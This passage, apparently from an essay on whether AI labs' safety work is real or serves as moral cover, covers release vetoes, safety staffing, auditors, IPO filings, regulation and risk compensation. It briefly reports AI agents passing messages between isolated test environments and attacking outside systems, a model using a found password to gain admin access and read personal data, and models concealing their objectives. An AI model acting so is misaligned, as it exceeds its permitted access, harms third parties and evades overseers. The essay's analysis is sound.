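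Calling the stricter protections "precautionary" somewhat understates the role of the rules. Anthropic explained in its announcement that the Responsible Scaling Policy required these protections unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. When the tests were inconclusive, Anthropic therefore had to add the safeguards. A reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was understandably confused about the difference between a model reaching ASL-3 and being treated as if it had.

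The safeguards changed the product. Classifiers scanned users' messages and Claude's replies and blocked a narrow range of material, at first only about biological weapons. They used extra computing power and sometimes blocked harmless requests. Vetted organisations could apply for exemptions. Anthropic also tightened security, including by limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held the model's weights, so that stealing them would take longer.

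Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day as Opus 4 but without the ASL-3 protections, because tests showed it had more modest abilities. The company faced the same commercial pressures with both models but treated them differently because of the test results. It could have added some filters to Opus 4 without any framework, to protect its reputation or avoid lawsuits. But it matched its safeguards to the policy's criteria one by one, which suggests that the policy was binding, at least on what its engineers built.

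There is much less reason to think it changed the date. Anthropic decided to prepare the protections after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, when it could see that its next big model might need them. It then paid outside hackers to attack the new classifiers while the older model was running behind them. This was sensible planning, and it let much of the safety work go ahead without delaying Opus 4. The new model's training data ran to March 2025, according to Anthropic's system card, so the company had less than twelve weeks to finish training the model, test it and launch it.

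The joint launch is weak evidence for the same conclusion. If the classifiers had been late, Anthropic could have released Sonnet 4 first and held Opus 4 back, though it may have preferred to market them together. If Anthropic would have failed its original rule on insiders, which it relaxed eight days before the launch, then it changed the rule to keep the date.

Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 didn't need them. It was still applying the ASL-3 standard six months later, when it released Claude Opus 4.5. If Anthropic had wanted only good publicity at launch, it would have had little reason to keep paying for the classifiers. It hasn't published when the classifiers were ready or when it originally meant to launch, so it is unclear whether they delayed the May 2025 release.

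## Whether safety staff can stop a launch

A safety team can make a model less dangerous without the power to stop its launch. But outsiders who hear that a lab has a safety team may assume that somebody there would stop a dangerous model, and they may be wrong if the team only gives advice. The charge of moral cover therefore fits an advisory team better than one with a veto.

The table shows who has a say at the three labs. The entries for Anthropic describe its policy as it stood in 2025.

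| Lab | Person or body | Power over a release | Known block |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee | Advises | None |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a delegate | Decides | GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company cancelled |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board | Can block | Two formal requests for a delay |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Decides jointly with the chief executive | None of the officer's own |
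| Anthropic | Chief executive | Decides jointly with the officer | The Mythos models, for about four months |
| Anthropic | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Hear of the decision first; the board can replace the chief executive | None |
| Google DeepMind | Internal safety councils | Approve the response when a model reaches a warning level | None |

### OpenAI

OpenAI's staff test a model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group. The group judges whether the model has reached a dangerous threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's leaders can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster".

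The leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and choose its chair, so a member who objected too often could lose the seat without being fired. The group does have the final say on one matter, whether an ambiguous model falls under the framework.

The real power to block a release lies above the safety staff, with OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI said in its 2024 *Update on safety and security practices* that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. The committee's position became stronger in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. The committee stayed with the nonprofit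 and can order safety measures, including halting a release. On safety and security issues, directors must consider only OpenAI's charitable mission. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, notes that these issues include everything the committee decides.

Kolter testified in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that its requests for more data had also caused delays on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. This is the best evidence that someone other than a chief executive can delay a launch at a leading lab. But Kolter did not say which models the committee delayed or for how long, so outsiders cannot match the two requests to the delays OpenAI has announced. The length matters because a company may accept a delay of a few days much more readily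 than one of several months.

The committee's members work part-time, and in its September 2026 update Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had dedicated staff. Everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had agreed to have a second director who served only the nonprofit in place by late October, but had not yet named one. The two new directors it had appointed to both boards run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

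Part-time directors depend on what the company tells them. Helen Toner, a former director, testified at the same trial that she was used to the board "not being very informed about things" (Lopatto, 2026).

A veto over releases also doesn't help if the danger comes before the release. In May 2026 a team at OpenAI noticed that AI agents from supposedly separate test environments were leaving each other messages, but didn't understand what this meant. On 27 June the company's incident responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. The attack on Hugging Face followed. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about these earlier warnings. None of these events involved a launch, so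 the committee could have judged every release correctly and still missed them.

OpenAI has since proposed an earlier check. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it said labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, an "aspirational north star". How much this would restrain OpenAI depends on who could reject a document and stop the run.

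California's SB 53 probably doesn't give safety staff a veto either. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law, and in it the company says that recommendations from its Safety Advisory Group inform its reasons for accepting a risk. A chief executive who read the group's advice and overruled it would not obviously be breaking that promise.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

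Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model had reached a threshold and whether the company could release it. That gave the officer more formal power than anyone on OpenAI's safety staff. But Jared Kaplan, who took over the post in 2024, is a co-founder of Anthropic, so the officer was hardly an outside check on the founders.

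The two had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Anthropic set up the Trust so that people with no shares in the company would eventually choose a majority of its directors. The Trust's power over a launch is therefore indirect. The directors it chooses could replace a chief executive who ignored them, but that would be a drastic way to settle a disagreement about one model. When Anthropic announced the arrangement in 2023, it said a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

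There is no public case of the officer, the board or the Trust stopping a model that Dario Amodei wanted to release. Anthropic's leaders decided on every known delay. The checks may be weak, or the people who could have used them may have agreed with Amodei, and the public record doesn't show which.

Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, internal councils review and approve the company's response when a model reaches a warning level. One of them, the AGI Safety Council, also reviews how well the company follows the framework. If "approve" has its usual meaning, a council can block a response. But the councils are part of the company, and there is no public case of one doing so.

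No trust or foundation oversees Google DeepMind. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board, and the founders later spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended those talks. DeepMind's safety staff can appeal to senior executives, but those executives work for the company that sells the models.

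### The Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had worked on safety at DeepMind, would lead it. OpenAI gave them four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much more intelligent than people. The team planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, then use a great deal of computing power to run many copies of it on the problem.

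OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. The promise was unusually concrete and helped to attract researchers, but the team's share of the total would shrink as the company bought more chips. If OpenAI had 100 units at the time and later had 400, the team's 20 units would be only 5% of its computing power.

The team did real research, including a December 2023 study of whether a weak supervisor can control a stronger model, as people might one day have to. The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers, including wrong ones, from a model about as capable as GPT-2. When the training method also encouraged GPT-4 to favour its own answers where they differed from the weaker model's, it performed at about the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, well above its supervisor but below its full ability.

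In mid-May 2024, six months after the board crisis, Sutskever and Leike announced that they were leaving OpenAI. On 17 May Leike explained on X that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time, and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggling for computing power. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed in a reply that OpenAI had a lot more to do. News outlets reported the same day that OpenAI had disbanded the team and was spreading its work across other research groups.

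A few days later Fortune reported that the team had never received close to the promised 20%, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team. OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. The company had never settled how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% every year, 5% in each of four years, or very little at first and most of it at the end. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI could hardly have broken its promise after ten months, but it disbanded the team before providing the rest.

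This is a better example of safety-washing than most because OpenAI made a specific public promise and, if Fortune's sources were right, people who relied on it had a false impression of the team's resources. OpenAI's leaders may still have meant the promise when they made it in July 2023. Demand for ChatGPT was growing quickly and chips were scarce, which could have made the promise hard to keep, and the team had no way to hold the leaders to it.

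John Schulman, another co-founder, took over OpenAI's alignment research, then left that August for Anthropic, which Leike had joined in May. Kolter testified in 2026 that other teams were continuing some of the Superalignment team's research and some of the work of the AGI Readiness team, which OpenAI closed in October 2024.

### Reorganisations since 2024

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, the head of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks, stepped down in the spring of 2025 and became an intern on a healthcare team. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* quotes a spokesperson who said OpenAI had brought "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group". In December 2025 the company was advertising for a new head of preparedness, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025).

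In July 2026, Johannes Heidecke left OpenAI after two years as head of safety systems. Saachi Jain replaced him, at first temporarily. The safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title is vice president of research and safety. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

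The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI denied it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain. No one appears to have lost a job, and both sides agree that senior staff in different teams are responsible for different dangers. They disagree about whether this still amounts to a Preparedness team.

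It is unclear whether anyone below Jain still looks at all the dangers together. OpenAI's legal framework of May 2026 mentions a head of preparedness, but the spokesperson's statement in August does not. Splitting the work could put each expert closer to the people building the models, but it could also make it harder to notice when several moderate problems add up to a serious one.

### How much goes to safety

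Kolter gave an unusually clear staffing figure at the 2026 trial, testifying that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI (Lopatto and Field, 2026). That would be 5% of a company of 4,000 people, or 2.5% of one of 8,000. The safety groups he described include people who build guardrails, run dangerous-capability tests, train models to act on human values, write the rules for how models should behave, and investigate misuse.

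Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people had been working on the long-term safety of human-level AI and that only about 16 were left. Kolter counted many kinds of work that Kokotajlo left out, so their estimates don't show that safety staffing grew twelvefold in two years.

The other labs' figures are harder to use. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and publicising the risks, but he gave no number. The share can't be calculated from Anthropic's staff transfers that autumn either, because the company gave no totals. Google DeepMind's safety researchers reported in 2024 that their team had grown by 39% the year before and by 37% so far that year, but they didn't compare this with the growth of the rest of the company.

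Computing power might be a better measure than staff, since a researcher without chips can do little, but similar figures can cover different work. The 20% overhead that Constantin reported for OpenAI's new monitoring is for watching models at work, while the 20% promised in 2023 was for research on controlling future ones. Spending is even harder to compare, because a lab would first have to decide what counts as safety. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell.

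### Outside evaluators and auditors

Evaluators from METR now have employee-like access at Anthropic. Amodei defined their role as checking that the company keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents, and helping to assess whether its models and training methods are trustworthy, but he did not include stopping a launch.

These evaluators can still make a launch more awkward. METR publishes its own assessments, so if a company released a model over its objections, the public could quickly find out. Unlike outside testers who receive a finished model a week before launch, evaluators inside the company can also look at training, where OpenAI's trouble with Hugging Face began.

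Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. But a bank supervisor represents a regulator with legal powers over the bank, while METR is a nonprofit that Anthropic invited in. The comparison would be closer if lawmakers gave a public agency the power to act on evaluators' findings and adopted the principles Amodei set out in November, which include embedded evaluators and compulsory testing and auditing.

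The American government has arranged a broader but less specific agreement. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline implements the voluntary White House accord of September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors will check.

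The first requirement may change little for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which already have safety teams. The auditors could matter more if the standards make each company write down who must approve a release and let the auditors check whether that person approved it.

### Influence without a veto

Safety staff can reply that a veto is a poor measure of their influence. If managers expect an objection, they may fix the problem before anyone raises it, leaving no block on record. Kolter's testimony partly supports this, since the committee's questions caused more delays than its formal requests did. Putting safety under a research leader could help in the same way. A safety specialist who helps plan a training run can prevent a fault that a separate reviewer would find only at the end. However, the leader who hears the specialist's objections would also be responsible for delivering better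 models.

The Hugging Face affair also shows the limits of formal power. OpenAI's responders saw a warning sign in June but did not think they needed to stop the test. A veto would have changed nothing unless they had judged the danger differently, and good judgement depends on training and culture.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a lab's safety staff persuade their leaders or ask only for what the leaders already want. A record of disagreements would help. OpenAI has the material for one, since its framework requires it to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. The company could publish how often the group asked for more testing or stronger safeguards, how much time and money this would have taken, and what the leaders did. Not For Private Gain has asked for similar disclosures about the board's committee.

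The share of recommendations that leaders accept could mislead, because it doesn't reflect how much the company gives up to follow each one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the group makes 20 recommendations in a year and the leaders accept 19. If each of the 19 took an engineer an afternoon, and the rejected one would have delayed a launch by two months, the group had influence only when its recommendations were easy to follow. A single recommendation that required a large sacrifice, and that the leaders first resisted and then followed, would be better evidence of influence than all 19. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra may be such a case, but OpenAI has not said whether its leaders needed persuading.

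Requests for computing power are another good test, because chips used for safety research can't be used for products. Fortune reported that OpenAI's Superalignment team didn't get the chips it asked for, even though the company had publicly promised them and its chief scientist co-led the team.

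## Whether visible safety work reassures recruits, investors, customers and lawmakers

OpenAI's promise of chips for its Superalignment team helped it recruit people to that team. Moral cover depends on this kind of reassurance leading people to take a job, buy shares or decide not to write a bill.

### Recruits

Dario Amodei partly supports the critics' point. He says many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He has talked to a lot of these people, but he also has an interest in believing them, and he doesn't say how many there were.

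Data on job moves fit his account without confirming it. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks technology workers' careers, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. The ratio for Google DeepMind was nearly eleven to one. SignalFire credited Anthropic's culture and the freedom it gives researchers. A small, fast-growing company that hands out valuable shares would also attract people, whatever its safety practices.

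In an experiment published in 2019, Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List set up a real company to hire people for data entry, and varied what job seekers learned about the pay and the social purpose of the work. Advertising the social purpose raised the number of applicants by 25%, about as much as raising the hourly wage from $11 to $15. It also attracted people who worked faster and made fewer mistakes. AI researchers earn far more and choose between several good offers, so the percentages won't carry over to them, but advertising a social purpose probably still helps to recruit them.

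This is decent evidence that safety work helps a lab hire, but weaker evidence that it speeds up the race. Hiring an engineer who would otherwise have built models at OpenAI only moves them from one competitor to another. It adds talent to the race if the engineer would otherwise have stayed out of the leading labs, like the dozens of Anthropic staff who, according to Mikhail Samin, would refuse the same job elsewhere. Amodei doesn't say how many of his recruits are in that position, or how many of them went to safety teams.

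### Investors and Anthropic's share listing

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published the registration document that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Its first public share sale followed in November.

On its cover page, Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the company's legal form, a public benefit corporation, as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. The directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most matters other than the Long-Term Benefit Trust's choice of directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust, so the arrangement may protect the mission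 less than the cover page suggests.

Anthropic's IPO filing devotes far more words to warnings than to promises. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Besides warning of danger to humanity, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed system settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic also said that its success depended on having the best models, and that their abilities might advance faster than its safety measures.

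Some of these warnings concern the safety work itself. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's admission that its ability to measure its models' alignment "may decline" because the models are getting better at concealing their objectives. Claude also does a growing share of the safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the research meant to detect it. Anthropic added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

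Readers disagreed about how frank the document was. Mills called it unusually candid. Mowshowitz thought it played down the danger "quite a lot", mentioning extinction only briefly and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He also thought it played down the company's willingness to pay for safety, to make Anthropic look as much like a normal business as possible. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing said little about the risks to anyone but investors, and proposed that AI companies write a second prospectus for the public.

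Investors bought Anthropic's shares eagerly when it went public. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) gives the planned range as $70 to $78. At $83, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, 55% more than in its last private funding round in May, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that the sale raised $81.3 billion, the most ever for an IPO, and that the shares opened at $111.50. They closed at just over $97, even though worries about AI had pushed the main American indexes to seven-month lows that day, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

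The warnings did not frighten investors away, but that doesn't show that safety work reassured them, which the charge of moral cover also requires. Growth is a simpler explanation. Anthropic took in $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, three and a half times its revenue for all of 2025. A commentator quoted by CBS News attributed the jump and the volatility to the company's enormous potential and to disagreement about how profitable it would be.

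By comparison, SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June, although it owns xAI, which did badly in the Future of Life Institute's safety grades. SpaceX also sells rockets and satellite internet, so the comparison is imperfect, but a poor reputation for AI safety evidently didn't stop it from raising nearly as much.

Anthropic tells investors that its reputation for safety is valuable. According to extracts in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026), the company warned that any safety controversy, "whether actual or perceived", could significantly damage its business. But it also listed safety as a disadvantage, since the regulation it advocates could slow its growth compared with its competitors. Safety probably mattered far more to Anthropic's first backers, such as Jaan Tallinn, who cared about AI risk and invested before the company had any revenue.

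### Customers and the public

The best test of whether safety work reassures customers would be an experiment that showed a lab's safety framework to some people but not others, then compared how much each group trusted the lab or bought its product. Good experiments of this kind are scarce for AI labs. In a 2025 survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, most people said they would trust an AI system more if there were assurances such as human oversight or independent checks, but people often say such things in surveys and then use whichever product is convenient.

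One episode suggests that some consumers act on a lab's principles. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and within days it was the top free app in Apple's American App Store. But these users were responding to a well-publicised dispute with the government, not to a system card, and some were probably just curious. The dispute may also have put off other buyers. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

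The general public does not seem very reassured. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In 2025 it found that 50% were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021. Gallup found the same year that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Worry rose while the labs built up their safety teams and published their frameworks, though it might have risen even faster without them.

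Part of the explanation may be that safety staff alarm people. Jacob Coxon's resignation reached a very large audience because current employees agreed with him, but these surveys were taken too early to show how it affected opinion. Anthropic says in its own prospectus that people "within our organization" have raised concerns about existential risk. Lansing suspects that Amodei could hardly have contradicted Coxon in September, when a draft of the prospectus was already on file.

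People who are alarmed about AI can still trust a particular company. Lansing argues that speaking loudly about the dangers is good public relations for Anthropic, because it makes the company look trustworthy to a suspicious public. The Pew question can't test this because it covers companies in general. Researchers would have to ask people about each lab by name, before and after an event such as Coxon's resignation.

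### The Federal Trade Commission inquiry

At the end of September 2026 it became public that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, was investigating whether OpenAI and Anthropic had misled their customers. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported that the inquiry came amid scrutiny of security incidents that the public had not previously known about. In mid-October, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the FTC had subpoenaed both companies. The agency wanted internal records on safety incidents, privacy policies and the risks of autonomous AI, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* (2026). On 26 October, the day Anthropic's prospectus came out, the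 FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

The FTC has used roughly the same definition of deception since 1983. It has three parts:

1. A company makes a claim, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead.
2. It would mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably.
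3. The matter is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

This is close to a legal definition of safety-washing. Materiality is also part of what the charge of moral cover has to establish, since a claim that affects nobody's choices can't help a lab. But the FTC normally presumes that an explicit claim is material, without having to find a customer who changed their mind. A ruling against a lab would therefore show that it had misled people about something important, but not how many of them had cared about it.

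Regulators usually treat vague statements, such as "safety is at the heart of everything we do", as ordinary boasting. This gives a careless lab a reason to replace specific promises with vague reassurances, which would make its safety claims less useful.

Anthropic told investors that regulators "have and could continue to use our disclosures" as grounds for scrutinising it more closely than less transparent competitors. If that is right, publishing safety information has increased regulators' resistance to the company. The claim also serves Anthropic's interests, since a company under investigation benefits if people believe its honesty is the reason.

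A subpoena doesn't establish that anyone lied. Even if the FTC finds deception, it will say little about moral cover. The agency can also act against "unfair" practices without showing that a claim was false, but it must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh.

### Lawmakers

The best evidence that voluntary promises can hold off regulation comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), the political scientists Neil Malhotra and Michael Tomz and the psychologist Benoît Monin ran experiments on American voters, environmental activists and government officials. They told some participants that companies had joined a voluntary programme to limit environmental damage. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict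 regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

That last result complicates the case for a race to the top. Amodei wants rivals to copy Anthropic's practices, but if they do, officials may see less need for a law. Whether that is bad depends on how good the practices are. The result may not hold outside the study, because the participants were answering questions about hypothetical programmes, and real officials also hear from lobbyists, campaigners and frightened constituents.

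The history since 2023 supports both sides. The companies that made voluntary promises to the Biden administration in July 2023 said they would keep them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, so the promises were formally an interim measure until legislation. Three months later, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress had still not passed a general law on frontier models by autumn 2026.

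The states did more, and California's SB 53 is hard to imagine without the voluntary frameworks that came first. But SB 53 was a second attempt, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Lansing points out that Anthropic opposed SB 1047 and then endorsed the far weaker SB 53. This criticism is a little unfair, because after SB 1047's author amended it, Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

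Anthropic says that nothing stronger was possible. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take, so a detailed law could easily have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. The company therefore supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, which would produce the evidence for better ones. He now thinks the time for binding rules has come, and compares them to the Federal Aviation Administration's regulation of aircraft. Under his proposal, outside experts would test the largest models for four kinds of danger, and the government could block a release.

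This is a reasonable account of why Anthropic asked for so little at first, but a critic could describe the same events as three years of delay. Amodei himself worries that the early steps governments are now taking are at least a year behind the technology. The two descriptions differ on whether Congress would have acted sooner if the labs had promised nothing. Voluntary promises were probably not the main obstacle, because Congress usually moves slowly on technology and many members disliked the idea of regulating AI for reasons unrelated to safety teams.

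The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the leading American companies signed on 29 September 2026, is more likely to substitute for a law. They signed it when pressure for a law was high, after the Hugging Face incident, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. It covers most of the industry, and Malhotra and his colleagues found the largest effect under that condition. It also recommends some of what campaigners want, including evaluators inside the labs, but makes none of it compulsory.

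On the other hand, the accord could make a law easier to pass by settling practical questions. Once the companies have auditors and the government has written standards for them to apply, Congress could make the arrangement compulsory fairly easily. Stan reports that Democrats will control both chambers in 2027. If members who wanted a law before September start to cite the accord as a reason to wait, that will be some evidence that it is substituting for a law.

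Anthropic's draft federal bill shows another way a reputation for safety can influence lawmakers. Anthropic's Anthony Cimino said the company wrote it because policymakers, some of whom might regulate Anthropic, asked to see what its proposals would look like as legislation. Mowshowitz judged the bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. He also rejected the defence that the bill left out things Anthropic wanted, since people in Washington read a draft bill as a statement of what its author is asking for.

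But the reputation has also reduced Anthropic's influence. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* that the company warned investors its views might lead to problems including investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts and visa trouble for its staff. Some of this was already happening. The Department of War had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", and although a district court largely sided with the company in August, a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September. So although safety work has reassured some lawmakers, it has also given parts of the Trump administration a reason to distrust Anthropic.

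### A lab's own staff

Safety work might also affect the people who do it and their colleagues. Moral licensing is the idea that people can behave less carefully after a good deed because they feel they have earned some slack. An engineer at a lab, for example, might worry less about a rushed launch because the company does so much for safety. Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, made a similar argument about a whole company in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively, and even to challenge the American government. This is his opinion of Anthropic's motives, which he did not measure.

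John List and Fatemeh Momeni looked for the effect among real workers in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2017). They hired more than 3,000 people online to transcribe images of short German texts. Workers could easily shirk and still be paid, for example by declaring a readable image unreadable. List and Momeni told some of them that the employer would also give money to charity, and told others nothing about it. About 20% more workers shirked when they knew of the donation. This is a relative increase, so if 25 workers in 100 would have shirked anyway, the donation would raise the number to 30. The effect was larger when List and Momeni presented the donation as made on the workers' behalf. This fits moral licensing, since those workers had more reason to feel that the good deed was theirs.

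The wider research is weaker. In a well-known 2009 experiment by Sonya Sachdeva, Rumen Iliev and Douglas Medin, people who had written about themselves using flattering words gave an average of $1.07 to charity, compared with $2.71 for people who had used neutral words. The experiment had only 46 participants. Irene Blanken and colleagues tried three times to reproduce results from the same paper, once with 940 people, and failed each time.

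In 2015, Blanken and two colleagues combined 91 studies of moral licensing and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. With an effect that size, a randomly chosen person who has just done something good will behave worse than a randomly chosen person who hasn't about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. But journals prefer to publish positive results, which inflates averages like this one. When Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected for that in 2019, one method gave 0.18, or about 55%, and another gave almost exactly zero.

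Amanda Rotella and colleagues found a pattern that may matter more for AI labs, which do much of their safety work in public. Across 111 experiments, the average licensing effect was 0.61 when somebody else had seen the good deed and only 0.14 when nobody had. They concluded that licensing is mostly about reputation. People take liberties when they expect the good deed to give them moral cover, so that others give them the benefit of the doubt, and much less because they feel privately virtuous.

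Conditions in these experiments differ greatly from those in an AI lab. List and Momeni's workers did a short job for a stranger and cheated the employer, whereas a morally licensed engineer would be helping the employer at the public's expense. The charitable donation was also unrelated to the transcription work, while safety work bears directly on a lab's product. People who spend their days looking for ways a model could cause a disaster may become more careful about launches. A lab's decision to release a model also involves many people, some of whose job is to raise objections.

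Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong studied a more relevant kind of decision in *License to Ill* (2013), which covered 49 large American companies. Companies with a better record of social responsibility later treated the people affected by their business somewhat worse, especially if the chief executive made a public show of being moral. The sample was small and the study was not an experiment, so the result could easily be a coincidence or reflect something else about the companies, but it is the sort of result that critics of the labs would predict.

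The labs' histories are inconclusive. OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety tests ten months after announcing the Superalignment team. This sequence fits moral licensing, but competition alone could also explain the hurry, since Google and Anthropic were catching up with OpenAI during those months.

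## Whether better safety techniques lead labs to take more risk

Safety work could speed up the race even if it misled nobody. A lab that gets better at making models safe can release them sooner, or build more powerful ones, without accepting more danger. This is risk compensation. Unlike moral licensing, it requires only that staff notice the danger has fallen, not that they feel virtuous.

The idea is familiar from road safety. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to compulsory car safety features by driving more recklessly, which cancelled out the lives saved. Later studies of seat belts have mostly found a smaller effect.

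The philosophy paper *AI Safety* (2024) illustrates the worst case with a rock climber who is bound to fall. Chalk improves her grip, so she climbs higher and falls further. Similarly, if an AI system is certain to fail one day, safety measures that only postpone the failure until the system is more powerful make things worse. The argument is valid, but it assumes that failure is inevitable. Most safety researchers hope to prevent it, or at least to learn enough beforehand to make it survivable.

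### A toy example

Suppose a lab chooses a speed *s* and has a level of safety skill *k*. Its chance of causing a disaster is *s*/*k*, so doubling the speed doubles the danger and doubling the skill halves it. The lab values speed at ln(*s*), which makes every doubling worth the same amount, and a disaster would cost it 10 units. It therefore picks the speed that maximises

ln(*s*) − 10*s*/*k*.

At speed *s* and skill *k*, a small increase in speed adds 1/*s* of benefit and 10/*k* of harm per unit. These are equal when *s* = *k*/10, so the lab accepts a 10% risk whatever its skill.

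| Invented case | Speed | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Skill is 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Skill is 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Skill is 200, but a shortage of chips caps speed at 10 | 10 | 5% |
| Skill is 100, but the lab believes it is 200 | 20 | 20% |

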